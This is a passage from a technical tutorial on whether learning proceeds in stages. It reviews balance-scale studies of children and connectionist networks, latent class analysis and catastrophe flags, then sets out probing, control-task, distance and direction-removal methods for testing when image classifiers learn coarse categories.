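Schapiro and McClelland (2009), in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*, rebuilt the network and trained it on all 625 combinations of weights and distances, plus nine extra copies of each item with equal distances. As a result, only weight mattered in 1,250 of the 1,750 training items. The network therefore becomes sensitive to weight before distance, and its answers fit Rule I before they fit Rule II. Shultz, Mareschal and Schmidt (1994), in *Modeling Cognitive Development on Balance Scale Phenomena*, report that the original network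 went through the first three stages but then shifted back and forth between Rules III and IV. They also list the extra equal-distance items among its limiting assumptions, although their own networks skipped the first two stages without a similar bias. The frequency of the training items largely determines whether there is a Rule I stage, just as common labels can determine which errors an image classifier makes first.

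### Latent class analysis

Siegler's cut-off of four departures is arbitrary. Latent class analysis replaces it with a statistical model in which learners belong to a few hidden classes, and all members of a class have the same probability of getting a given item right. It works as follows:

1. The analyst chooses a number of classes and any constraints, for example that all distance items are equally hard for members of the same class.
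2. A program searches for the class sizes and probabilities that make the observed answers most likely. It assumes that within a class, getting one item right says nothing about getting another right. The probability of a whole pattern of answers is then the sum over classes of [class share × product over items of (p if right, 1 − p if wrong)], where p is the class's probability of getting that item right.
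3. The analyst compares how many learners should give each pattern with how many did, and rejects the model if the two differ too much.
4. She repeats this with other numbers of classes and keeps the simplest model that fits well enough.
5. She interprets the classes, as rules if their probabilities resemble a rule's predictions, and assigns each learner to the most probable class.

A study described below, *Evidence for the Phase transition from rule I to rule II* (Jansen and van der Maas, 2001), provides an example. Its pretest had three distance items and one item each of the weight, conflict-weight and conflict-distance types. The analysis found three classes:

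| Class | Share of children | Distance | Weight | Conflict-weight | Conflict-distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule I | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Rule II | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Rule 0 (no clear rule) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Suppose a child gets one distance item right, misses the other two, and answers the remaining items as Rules I and II predict. For Rule I the product is 0.52 × 0.02 × 0.98² × 0.98 × 1 × 1 = 0.0098. For Rule II it is 0.39 × 0.90 × 0.10² × 0.98 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.0019, and for the third class it is 0.0002. The child has an 82 per cent probability of belonging to the Rule I class. If she gets two distance items right instead, she has a 99 per cent probability of belonging to the Rule II class. The model has no class for a child halfway between the rules, so it classifies her as a rule user who slipped. Under the model, 24 per cent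 of the Rule II class should get exactly two distance items right.

The fit test in step 3 can expose this if the slips are not random. A child who is becoming sensitive to distance should miss mainly the items where the distances differ least. In the pretest, the distances differed by two pegs in two items and by one peg in the third. But the analysis constrained all three items to be equally hard within a class, so the estimated probabilities could not show this sign of gradual change, although the model might have fit less well overall.

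In *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis*, Jansen and van der Maas (1997) applied latent class analysis to data from 484 pupils in Grades 7 and 8 and found that the pupils used rules. Some of these rules differed from Siegler's, none of the pupils had acquired the correct rule, and the rules of the transitional period were hard to identify. No latent class model fitted data simulated with McClelland's network, and they concluded that rules cannot characterise the network's behaviour. This is evidence against a few fixed patterns of answers with random slips, but it does not rule out fast change, because a network could shift quickly between two states in which its answers still varied with the distances.

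Quinlan, van der Maas and colleagues (2007), in *Re-thinking stages of cognitive development*, tested a different kind of network, built by the cascade-correlation algorithm. As Shultz and colleagues describe it, the algorithm starts without hidden units and trains only the connections to the outputs. When the error stops falling fast enough, it trains a pool of candidate hidden units, adds the one whose activity correlates best with the remaining error, and freezes that unit's incoming weights. It then retrains the connections to the outputs. The network changes gradually as its weights are trained and abruptly when a unit is added, so it seems well suited to produce stages.

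Quinlan and colleagues analysed these networks with multi-group latent class analysis. The method usually fits several groups of learners together, so an analyst can keep the classes the same across groups while letting their shares differ. The results strongly suggested that the networks could not master torque. The networks did acquire some of the rules that people use, but they also tended to acquire rules that nobody had seen before. Classes found in a network's errors may therefore differ from the classes a person would have, much as the communities in ResNet-50's confusions did not match the official superclasses.

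Schapiro and McClelland object that the results of latent class analysis depend on the analyst's choices. The 2001 study tested the children again later in the same session and fitted separate classes to the posttest, which gave four classes instead of three. The share of children in the Rule II class fell from 39 to 32 per cent, although their scores had risen. Schapiro and McClelland then applied the same classes to both tests:

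| Classes used | Rule I, before → after | Rule II, before → after | Rule III, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classes for each test | 52% → 37% | 39% → 32% | none → 21% |
| Pretest classes for both | 52% → 37% | 39% → 50% | none |
| Posttest classes for both | 52% → 37% | 24% → 32% | 15% → 21% |

Rule II now becomes more common either way. The objection applies mainly to the border between Rules II and III, since the shares for Rule I are the same in every row. A more basic worry is that every latent class model assumes discrete classes, so a good fit is convincing evidence of them only if a gradual model fits worse.

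### Catastrophe flags

Catastrophe theory is a branch of mathematics about systems that jump when conditions change smoothly. Van der Maas and Molenaar (1992), in *Stagewise Cognitive Development*, proposed it as a source of formal tests for stages. Their main model, the cusp, relates a behaviour Z to two conditions, X and Y, through

Z³ − YZ − X = 0.

For Y = −3, each X has one solution, and Z rises smoothly as X rises. For Y = 3, there are three solutions when X lies between −2 and 2. The middle one is unstable, so the system does not stay there. If X rises from −3, Z stays on the lowest solution until X reaches 2, where that solution disappears and Z jumps from −1 to 2. If X then falls, Z stays on the highest solution until X reaches −2, where Z drops from 1 to −2.

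The model implies several signs of a jump, known as catastrophe flags:

- *Bimodality.* Scores from many learners form two peaks, one for each stable solution.
- *Inaccessible region.* Few or no scores fall between the peaks.
- *Sudden jump.* A small change in X produces a large change in Z.
- *Hysteresis.* The jump up and the jump back happen at different values of X, here 2 and −2.
- *Divergence.* As Y increases, learners who started out almost alike end up far apart.

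Van der Maas and Molenaar illustrate hysteresis with a frightened dog. It has to become very angry before it attacks, but once it attacks, it keeps attacking even when its anger subsides.

In this theory, X and Y have to change smoothly, so a jump caused by an abrupt change in conditions does not count as a stage transition. This excludes the jumps in ResNet-50's modularity that followed cuts in its learning rate. Small weight updates during training are not evidence against stages, because the equation for the cusp is also smooth. The sigmoidal transitions of deep linear networks come from smooth equations too.

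In *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996) replicated McClelland's network and tested it for stage transitions using methods based on catastrophe theory. They found no evidence of stage transitions, although similar tests on children had, and concluded that such networks cannot reproduce the children's results.

Raijmakers and colleagues also ran a discrimination-shift experiment to test whether such networks learn rules. In the usual form of this task, a learner sees black and white squares and circles and first learns to choose the black ones. The experimenter then changes which objects are correct. In a reversal, white becomes correct, so the answer changes for all four objects. In a shift to another dimension, squares become correct whatever their colour, so the answer changes only for the white square and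 the black circle. A learner that has the rule "go by colour" should find the reversal easier, because colour still matters. A learner that has a separate link from each object to an answer should find the shift easier, because fewer links have to change. They concluded that the networks' learning was compatible with such links and not with rules.

### The 314 children

Jansen and van der Maas then tested the flags in a 2001 study of 314 children aged 6 to 10, who answered 40 balance-scale items on paper. Z was the number of distance items a child got right, X was how well the child could perceive the difference between the two distances, and Y was the number of weights on each side.

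To look for jumps, the study presented nine distance items in a row, with the difference in distance rising from one peg to five and then falling back to one. It looked for three patterns of answers. In a sudden jump, a child first said "balance", then switched to the correct answer and kept giving it to the end. In a hysteresis pattern, she switched back as the difference fell, but at a smaller difference than the one at which she had started answering correctly. In a Maxwell pattern, she answered correctly for all differences above a certain size and for none below it, whether the difference was rising or falling. The Maxwell pattern is not a catastrophe flag, because simple graded sensitivity to distance would produce it.

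Of the 314 children, 7 showed hysteresis, 26 a sudden jump and 11 a Maxwell pattern. Another 100 said "balance" throughout and 102 were right throughout. The remaining 68 had missing answers or no clear pattern.

The sudden jumps are weaker evidence than their number suggests. In a control series, the difference in distance stayed at three pegs and only the shade of the weights changed, yet 9 children showed a sudden jump, so repetition alone may explain some of the 26. Also, 13 of the 26 switched as soon as the difference reached two pegs, so they got only the first of the nine items wrong. Hysteresis is stronger evidence because no child showed it in the control series, but only about one child in 45 showed it in the main series. In three of the seven cases, the switch back came just one peg lower than the switch to correct answers.

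The pretest scores supported the first two flags. With the conflict-weight item left out, a child using Rule I should score 1 out of 5 and a child using Rule II should score 4. The scores peaked at 1 and 4, and only 13 per cent of the children scored 2 or 3. The scores did not show divergence. Under the cusp model, they should have split into two peaks more clearly for items with five weights on each side than for items with one, but there was no significant difference.

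Four of the five flags were therefore present. But each child took part in only one session, so the experiment didn't track any child's development over months or years. The jumps occurred within that session, and the two peaks came from comparing different children.

### A gradual network with the same flags

Schapiro and McClelland gave the rebuilt network the same test, slightly shortened because its distances only went up to five. They trained ten copies and tested each after every epoch from 5 to 60, for 560 sessions in total. Even this ordinary network showed bimodality and a thinly populated region between the peaks. It showed no hysteresis or sudden jumps, but neither was possible, because the weights were fixed during the test and the network had no randomness, so it produced the same output for the same item on the way up and on the way down. Their absence is therefore not evidence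 about how the network learned.

They then added two mechanisms that operated only during testing. One was a little random noise in the input to each unit. The other was a gain g for each pair of hidden units, which multiplies a unit's summed input before the unit computes its activation:

activation = 1 / (1 + e^(−g × input)).

For an input of 1, raising g from 1 to 2 raises the activation from 0.73 to 0.88. After each item, the network adjusted its two gains to bring its outputs closer to the answer it had just given. For example, outputs of 0.83 and 0.21 count as "left", so the adjustment moved them towards 1 and 0. The network received no feedback on whether "left" was correct. Schapiro and McClelland interpret the gain as the attention a child pays to weight or distance.

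With 30 copies and 1,680 sessions, the extended network produced all three patterns at rates of the same order as the children's:

| Pattern | Children | Original network | Extended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hysteresis | 7 (2.2%) | 0 | 34 (2.0%) |
| Sudden jump | 26 (8.3%) | 0 | 87 (5.2%) |
| Maxwell | 11 (3.5%) | 91 (16.3%) | 92 (5.5%) |

The network also improved between the pretest and the posttest, as the children had. Schapiro and McClelland conclude that incremental changes can produce all four flags. A network that is already somewhat sensitive to distance needs only a slight increase in gain to get the last item right after missing the first.

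This undermines the view in earlier work that hysteresis proves a discontinuity. The mechanism is less secure as an explanation of the children's behavior, because Schapiro and McClelland tried several mechanisms and chose the one that matched these data best. An earlier version, which changed the connection weights during the test, also produced hysteresis and sudden jumps but did worse on the posttest than on the pretest. Nobody used the final version to predict the children's patterns before seeing them.

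The network also made fewer large changes than the children. Among the children who scored 1 on the pretest and higher on the posttest, 20 of 54 went straight to 4, compared with 7 of 65 such sessions for the network. Five children jumped suddenly when the difference reached four pegs, but the network never did in 1,680 sessions. More noise did not produce more leaps from 1 to 4. Schapiro and McClelland accept that a few children may have changed abruptly, perhaps by adopting an explicit rule.

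Schapiro and McClelland discuss a rival model, by Van Rijn and colleagues, in which a child either thinks of distance or does not, and having thought of it once makes it easier to think of again. When this effect is small, the model produces a Maxwell pattern. An intermediate effect produces hysteresis, and a large one produces a sudden jump. The same three patterns can therefore come from either all-or-none or graded use of distance. Only the frequencies of the patterns might distinguish the two, and Schapiro and McClelland point out that Van Rijn and colleagues had not compared their model's frequencies with the children's.

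Children also find an item easier when the two torques differ more, which favours gradual sensitivity. Shultz and colleagues note that simple rules cannot explain this effect, because a rule such as "the heavier side drops" applies no matter how much heavier that side is. Some defenders of rules reply that the effect exists only for extreme differences.

*The Balance-Scale Task Revisited* (Hofman, Visser and colleagues, 2015) later compared the two kinds of explanation directly by fitting three models to children's answers: discrete rules, a weighted sum of weight and distance, and a hybrid. Rules fitted best for 779 children tested on paper, while the hybrid fitted best for 808 children who used an online learning program with feedback, time pressure and rewards. Whether a learner appears to follow discrete rules may therefore depend on the test conditions as well as on what the learner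 knows. Jansen and van der Maas, who had defended the rule-based view, co-wrote the study. Its comparison is fairer to both views than a search for flags because a gradual model could have fitted best.

### Jumps that come from the scoring

Two of the flags can appear even when a network's outputs change gradually. Suppose its "left" output for three distance items starts at 0.5 and rises in a straight line by 0.0055, 0.0050 and 0.0045 per epoch. If an output above 2/3 counts as the answer "left", the network gets the first item right from epoch 31, the second from epoch 34 and the third from epoch 38. Over 60 epochs, its score is 0 at 30 checkpoints, 1 at three, 2 at four and 3 at 23. The scores have two peaks with few checkpoints between them. Since every output rose at a constant rate, both flags come from the threshold alone.

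Requiring several correct answers at once has a similar effect. If a task has ten independent parts and counts as solved only when all ten are right, raising the accuracy on each part from 0.80 to 0.95 raises the success rate from 0.80¹⁰ ≈ 0.11 to 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. Schaeffer and colleagues described this artefact in 2023 as one reason abilities of large language models can appear to emerge suddenly. A researcher would see the same artefact if they counted the animal–vehicle distinction as learned only once the network sorted ten out of ten pictures correctly.

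Averaging can also hide real jumps. If ten training runs each jump from chance to perfect group accuracy, the first at epoch 10, the second at epoch 20 and so on, the average rises by a tenth of that distance every ten epochs and looks gradual. Aligning the curves at their steepest points before averaging restores the jump, but it can also create a false one, because every noisy curve has a steepest point and aligning those points makes the noise add up.

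### A procedure for checkpoints

A researcher studying a network has an advantage over one studying children, because she can follow each learner from beginning to end and test it as often as she likes without changing it. She should start with a score that has no threshold. For a picture of a dog, one such score is the log-odds of the right group,

log[ (P(dog) + P(cat)) / (P(car) + P(truck)) ],

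averaged over many pictures. It is zero when the two groups are equally probable and 2.2 when the animals have 90 per cent of the probability. Plotting the summed probability as well is useful because the scale affects the shape of the curve. If the log-odds rise in a straight line from −4 to 4, the probability follows an S-shaped curve from 0.02 to 0.98. A plateau and a fast rise that appear on both scales are therefore better evidence of a stage than a rise that appears on only one.

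Next, she plots each run separately before looking at averages. She should also look at individual pictures, since the average can rise steadily even when the network learns each picture abruptly at a different time. A histogram of the log-odds at checkpoints during the rise shows whether the pictures form two peaks or shift together. Two peaks in these unthresholded scores are stronger evidence of abrupt learning than two peaks in a count of correct answers, but they can also mean that some pictures are easier. If so, the same pictures should be ahead in every run.

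The rise should include at least about five checkpoints, with enough before and after it to show that the score was stable in both periods. The learning rate and the mix of training images should stay constant throughout, so that neither can cause the rise.

Testing for hysteresis requires a change to the children's procedure, because a saved checkpoint always gives the same output for the same picture. The researcher has to keep training the network while slowly changing a condition, such as how blurred the pictures are, first in one direction and then back. If the network gains the distinction at one level of blur and loses it at another, the gap may be due to hysteresis, or to delay, because any network takes time to adjust. Repeating the experiment at half the speed helps to separate the two, since a gap caused by delay should shrink and one caused by hysteresis should largely remain.

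Finally, she compares a gradual and a staged model on runs that she did not use to fit them. A suitable gradual model is the curve of the one-layer network, which rises fastest at the start and then levels off. A simple staged model is

score = low + (high − low) / (1 + e^(−(t − m)/w)),

where t counts updates, m is the midpoint of the rise and w sets its width. The score takes about 4.4w updates to go from 10 to 90 per cent of the way up. With ten runs, she could fit both models to six of them and predict the other four. Because runs differ in speed, she may use a few checkpoints from each new run to stretch or compress the time axis, by the same method for both models, and then score the predictions on the rest.

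The staged model has more parameters, so it will usually fit the first six runs better, and only a better fit on the other four is evidence for it. Even then, the rise should be short compared with the plateau before it. A rise that takes 500 updates after a plateau of 5,000 is a stage by the definition used here, but one that takes 5,000 updates after a plateau of 500 is better described as gradual.

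## Checking the result inside the network

Even errors that pass all these tests do not settle whether activity in some layer separates animals from vehicles, or whether the network's answers depend on that separation. Probes and distance measures test the first claim, and interventions test the second.

### Probing every layer at every checkpoint

The researcher passes held-out pictures through every checkpoint and records each layer's activity. She fits two linear probes per layer on half of the pictures, one for the coarse target (animal or vehicle) and one for the fine classes, and scores both on the other half. She uses the same pictures and fitting method for every checkpoint, because otherwise a change in the probe could look like a change in the network. The probes are fitted to the true labels, whereas in GRAPHIC's main analysis they were fitted to the network's own answers.

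The raw accuracies of the two probes are not comparable. Guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy on two equal groups but only 1 per cent on a hundred classes. The coarse probe also has more training examples per label, since 10,000 pictures of 100 classes provide 5,000 for each of two equal groups but only 100 for each class. In addition, confusing a dog with a cat does not count as an error for the coarse probe. Correcting both accuracies for chance removes only the first of these advantages. If the groups differ in size, like the six animals and four vehicles of CIFAR-10, the researcher should first average the accuracy on animals with the accuracy on vehicles, because a probe that always answers "animal" would otherwise score 60 per cent.

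Random groupings of the same sizes have the same advantages as the real one, so they make a fairer comparison. The researcher splits the ten classes at random into groups of six and four, fits a two-way probe to the split, and repeats this many times. The table gives invented corrected accuracies for one layer.

| Target of the probe | Untrained network | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
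| Animals and vehicles | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Random groups, average | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.86 |
| Ten fine classes | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Real minus random groups | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.10 |

At the early checkpoint, the probe identifies the real groups much more accurately than random ones. By the late checkpoint, this difference has nearly disappeared, although the network still distinguishes the real groups. Once each class forms a tight cluster, a weighted sum can pick out almost any set of classes. In a layer with at least 99 units, it can split a hundred cluster centres in every possible way, unless the centres lie in a space of fewer than 99 dimensions. High accuracy on the coarse target late in training may therefore mean only that the layer distinguishes the fine classes.

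The untrained column gives the earlier control for similar pictures. Even with random weights, the probe reads the real groups better by 0.28, so training accounts for only 0.20 of the 0.48 at the early checkpoint. This baseline can be very high. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report the value of one of their inputs and found that, even before training, a linear probe could read this value from the last hidden layer with at least 98 per cent accuracy.

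A further test is to fit the coarse probe without horses and ships and then try it on those two classes. If it classifies horses as animals and ships as vehicles, it is using a property that the other members of each group share. A probe that had only learned a list of classes would get the new ones right only by chance. The shared property might still be grass or water in the background.

### Random labels as a control

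Testing probes on arbitrary labels comes from research on language. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed ELMo, a language model that represents each word in its context, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For their control task, they gave every word a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Because these labels follow no rule of grammar, a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

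A linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored about the same on the real task, 97.3 per cent, but 92.8 on the control, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Its real-task accuracy is much weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech, because a probe that memorises so well could have learned them itself. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised the selectivity to 16.6 and lowered the real-task accuracy only to 97.2 per cent.

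ELMo's layers also ranked differently on selectivity than on accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to access there. Researchers looking for the layer where a coarse concept forms should therefore compare selectivity as well as accuracy.

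The control has to be adapted for pictures, because the same word recurs in many sentences but each picture normally occurs once. If every picture received its own random label, nothing the probe memorised would help it label new pictures, and its test accuracy would be at chance. The random labels are therefore assigned to fine classes, which recur across pictures as words do across sentences. For example, all dogs and trucks could be labelled A, and all cats and cars B. This produces exactly the random groupings in the table above.

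Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the probe can learn the control task, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the probes read a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation too. This is easy to see with random groupings of classes, which become readable as the fine classes separate. Reporting accuracy on both the real and control tasks, and not only the difference, lets readers see this effect. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that the best solution to a control task is pure memorisation, which makes it a strange counterpart to a natural task. Despite these objections, *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents control tasks as the check on high probe accuracy.

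A control can also test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict success from a language model's internal states. Success rates differed between positions in the text, so a probe could have done well just by inferring the position. To control for this, the study shuffled the labels among states from the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the probes trained on shuffled labels. A researcher working with pictures can similarly shuffle the labels "animal" and "vehicle" among pictures with the same background. The accuracy of a probe trained on these shuffled labels shows how much of the original result the background could explain.

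### Distances between activity patterns

A probe searches for one weighted sum that works and ignores the rest of the layer's activity. Distances describe the whole arrangement. Suppose a layer has two units, with these average activities for the four classes:

| Class | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (0, 1) | (0, 3) |
| cat | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| car | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
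| truck | (4, 1) | (4, 3) |

At the early checkpoint, the distance within each group is 1. The average distance between groups is 4.06, since two of the four pairs are 4 apart and the other two are √17 ≈ 4.12 apart. The ratio of between-group to within-group distance is about 4.1. At the later checkpoint, the distance within groups has grown to 3 and the average distance between them to 4.5, so the ratio is 1.5. The network has moved the groups slightly further apart, but the ratio has fallen because the network now also separates dogs from cats. As with the within-group share of errors, she should therefore plot the two distances as well as their ratio.

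Representational similarity analysis compares one set of distances with another. Here the second set can be a template in which the distance is 0 for pairs within a group and 1 for pairs across groups. The researcher ranks the distances in each set and correlates the ranks. The correlation is 0.87 at both checkpoints because the order of the six distances has not changed, so it does not reflect the growth of fine distinctions that lowered the ratio. However, the method can compare systems whose units do not correspond, such as two networks or a network and a brain, as long as both respond to the same pictures.

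Individual pictures also vary around their class average, and this variation pulls the ratio towards 1. The average squared distance between pictures of two classes equals the squared distance between the class averages plus the scatter of each class. If each class has a scatter of 20, the average squared distance at the later checkpoint is 9 + 40 = 49 within groups and 20.5 + 40 = 60.5 between them, which gives a ratio of 1.2, compared with 2.3 without scatter. In a layer with many units, most of the scatter may lie in directions unrelated to the groups, and a linear probe could then separate the groups almost perfectly despite a ratio near 1.

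### Easy and early distinctions take up more room

Distance measures have another bias, which favours the kind of distinction the researcher is looking for. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained a small network to report two unrelated features of 32 inputs, each either 0 or 1. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. Tests on new inputs confirmed that the network had learned both perfectly. Yet Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) found in a follow-up, *Representation biases*, that the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance in the last hidden layer, while the hard feature explained about 5 per cent.

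This hides the hard feature from common methods. Researchers often plot activity along its first two principal components, the directions in which it varies most. In this network, the plot shows two clusters that follow the easy feature alone. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network still classified the easy feature perfectly but performed at chance on the hard one, and it needed at least four components to do better. Similarity analysis was also misleading, because two networks that both computed hard features could appear less similar to each other than each did to a network that computed only easy ones.

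The order of learning explains part of the bias. When the network learned the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still took up more variance. The rest of the bias seems to arise because a hard feature can be encoded in more ways, which spread its variance over more directions. Features that were rare in the training data also took up less variance than common ones of equal difficulty.

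The easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had mastered that feature, especially while accuracy on the hard feature was improving fastest. An increasing distance between animals and vehicles across checkpoints therefore does not by itself show that the network is still learning to tell them apart. The researcher should also check the coarse probe's accuracy.

The bias is not universal. In ResNet convolutional networks trained to report the colour, texture and shape of a single object, shape accounted for the most variance even though the networks learned colour first. The features in these experiments were also independent, whereas coarse and fine categories are not, since every dog is an animal. A coarse distinction learned early would probably dominate in the same way, but the experiments did not test one.

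Distances can also show when a network learned a category, as in *Neural correlates of learned categorical perception of visual stimuli with local features* (Pérez-Gay, Sicotte and colleagues, 2025). Categorical perception means that members of different categories come to look more different, or members of the same category more alike, than their physical features alone would suggest. People who learned to sort line drawings of fish into two kinds showed both effects in how their ratings of pairs of drawings changed after training. A convolutional network that learned to reproduce the same drawings without labels, and then to categorise them, also showed both effects. Its between-category and within-category distances changed abruptly when training with labels began and hardly changed afterwards.

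The fish differed in local features, such as the shape of a fin. In the group's earlier models, the categories differed in textures spread over the whole image, and the separation developed gradually. This suggests that the kind of feature affects whether a category forms suddenly or gradually, but the comparison is weak because the earlier models also had a different architecture. Pérez-Gay and colleagues present the fish network as a proof of concept. They trained it on few drawings and deliberately overfitted it, which they say greatly exaggerated the effect. The jump also coincided with the introduction of labels, so it does not count as a stage transition in the sense of catastrophe theory.

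### When errors and layers disagree

The error test shows whether errors fall within the groups more often than chance predicts, and the probe test shows whether the groups are separable in some layer. Groups count as separable if a probe decodes them better than random groupings and this advantage is larger than in an untrained network.

| Errors | Groups inside the network | What the result supports |
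|---|---|---|
| Grouped | Separable | The network represents the coarse distinction, but may not use it |
| Grouped | Not separable | Only the claim about behaviour |
| Not grouped | Separable | The network holds a distinction that its errors do not reveal |
| Not grouped | Not separable | No evidence for this distinction at this checkpoint |

If the errors are grouped but the probe does not show separable groups in the last hidden layer, the researcher should suspect her measurements. The output units compute their answers from that layer, so if the errors depend on the pictures, the layer must contain the grouping in some form. A weighted sum may be unable to detect it, or there may have been too few pictures to fit the probe. The errors may also have come from common labels, or the fine classes may already be distinct enough that random groupings separate equally well.

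Groups can be separable inside the network without producing grouped errors if later layers don't use the distinction, the network makes too few errors to show a pattern, or the output units cannot express the distinction. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, created an example of the last case with fine classes. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as airplane with dog, and trained a ResNet-18 on the merged labels. The network had no separate outputs for airplane and dog, so its errors could not show whether it distinguished them.

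Earlier work had found that late in training, a classifier's activity tends to become nearly identical for all training pictures with the same label, a phenomenon called neural collapse. This gave reason to expect that a network trained on merged labels would not keep the original classes apart. Yang and colleagues found five tight clusters, but each contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes. They used a clustering algorithm to split each merged label in two, without access to the original labels, and then trained a linear probe on the resulting ten groups. The probe labelled more than 93 per cent of the test pictures with the correct original class, about as well as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The smaller clusters were still visible after 1,000 epochs.

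This early demonstration may not extend to natural groups, because airplanes and dogs look so different that it may be easiest for a network to recognise them separately. When Yang and colleagues trained on the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100, whose members resemble each other, the classes within them separated only partially. Within "vehicles 1", bicycles and motorcycles overlapped, but both lay apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. The effect also depended on the architecture and did not appear in VGG, another convolutional network. These results leave open whether a given network trained only on "animal" and "vehicle" would separate a given pair of classes, such as dogs and cats.

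In the preprint *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) studied how very coarse training affects the arrangement of a whole layer. They trained networks on ImageNet with between 2 and 64 classes instead of 1,000. They created the classes by splitting the pictures at the median of each of the first few principal components of a pretrained network's activity, so three splits give eight classes. In a similarity analysis, networks trained on eight classes resembled activity in the higher visual areas of people and macaques at least as closely as networks trained on 1,000 did, and they were clearly closer to human judgements of which objects look alike. Networks trained on classes derived from raw pixels did worse than untrained networks, so coarse labels are useful only if they follow the right distinctions.

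This result is not evidence that coarse training preserves fine distinctions. Human judgements in this dataset strongly separate broad categories such as animals, food and vehicles, so a network that does the same scores higher in similarity analysis. The eight-class network also came closer to human judgements in all ten of the object categories examined. But each object's score in that comparison covered its similarity to every other object, including those in other categories, so it does not isolate how well the network tells one animal from another.

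Mehta and Bonner also show why a plot cannot replace a probe. They used the first two components of one pretrained network to define four classes, then plotted the activity of one of its layers. The four classes overlapped in that plot but were separate in a network trained on them. The pretrained network contained the information needed to define the classes, but that layer's activity was not organised around them. A researcher studying checkpoints could use a network trained only on coarse labels as a reference, because its layers show how activity looks when it is organised around the coarse distinction.

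### Removing the coarse direction

Separable groups leave the causal claim open. To test it, the researcher removes the coarse distinction from a layer and lets the remaining layers finish the computation. Let h be the layer's activity for a picture, m its average over all pictures, and w the direction, of length 1, along which animals and vehicles differ. She replaces h with

h′ = h − [(h − m) · w] w.

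This sets the activity along w to its average and leaves everything else unchanged. At the later checkpoint in the two-unit example, w is the first unit and its average is 2. The dog's activity moves from (0, 3) to (2, 3), and the truck's moves from (4, 3) to the same point. The cat's and the car's both move to (2, 0). Later layers can no longer distinguish a dog from a truck, but they can still distinguish a dog from a cat.

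If the network uses the coarse direction, removing it should therefore increase cross-group errors but preserve within-group discrimination. Suppose the network labels 100 dog pictures as 84 dogs, 12 cats, 2 cars and 2 trucks before the removal, and as 44 dogs, 6 cats, 6 cars and 44 trucks afterwards. Cross-group errors rise from 4 to 50, but "dog" still makes up about 88 per cent of the animal answers. Fine accuracy falls from 84 to 44 per cent, so it is the wrong measure of within-group discrimination.

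Removing the direction that separates dogs from cats should have the opposite effect, causing more confusion between the two animals but few new cross-group errors. If both predictions hold, general damage to the network is an unlikely explanation. As a further control, she removes random directions along which the activity varies about as much. The test also requires a checkpoint at which the network already tells dogs from cats better than chance, because otherwise it has no within-group discrimination to preserve.

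A failed prediction does not always mean that the network ignored the distinction. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) tested the method on small models that track a changing quantity, such as whether a string of digits has contained an odd number of ones so far. After removing the direction a probe had found, Jiang fitted a new probe to the altered activity. The new probe matched the original accuracy in almost every case, for example scoring 0.988 where the first had scored 0.987. If two units carry the same signal, the first probe may read only one of them, and removing the direction it found leaves the other unit intact. If the later layers also read that other unit, the network's answers do not change, even though it depends on the information.

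The remedy is to fit a linear probe, remove its direction, and repeat on what remains until no linear probe beats chance. Removing many directions is harmful in itself, so the researcher compares the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. On two of Jiang's three tasks, removing a single direction eliminated at most 4.9 per cent of the accuracy. Repeated removal eliminated between 78 and 98 per cent of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, against at most 4 per cent for random directions. On the third task, the procedure removed 100 of 128 directions. Removing that many random directions was also destructive, so Jiang compared the effects at 32 directions.

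He also found that the layer where a probe reads a quantity best can differ from the layer where removing that quantity's direction does the most damage. In one pretrained 12-layer model, the probe was nearly perfect at the top layer, but removal did the most damage several layers lower. The researcher should therefore try the removal at more than one layer.

Repeatedly removing a coarse concept might also destroy the fine distinctions that should survive, so she should check after each step that a probe can still separate dogs from cats. Even a successful removal may leave the network's answers unchanged. Suppose three units represent the dog as (2, 1, 0), the cat as (2, −1, 0), the car as (−2, 0, 1) and the truck as (−2, 0, −1). Setting the first unit to zero gives both groups the same average, and no weighted sum can then separate animals from vehicles. But the four classes still have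 different values. If the output for "dog" follows the second unit and the output for "car" the third, every answer stays correct. Jiang saw something similar in one training run, where the model still solved the task after the removal had left linear probes at chance. The model evidently could still use the information in another form, or from elsewhere.

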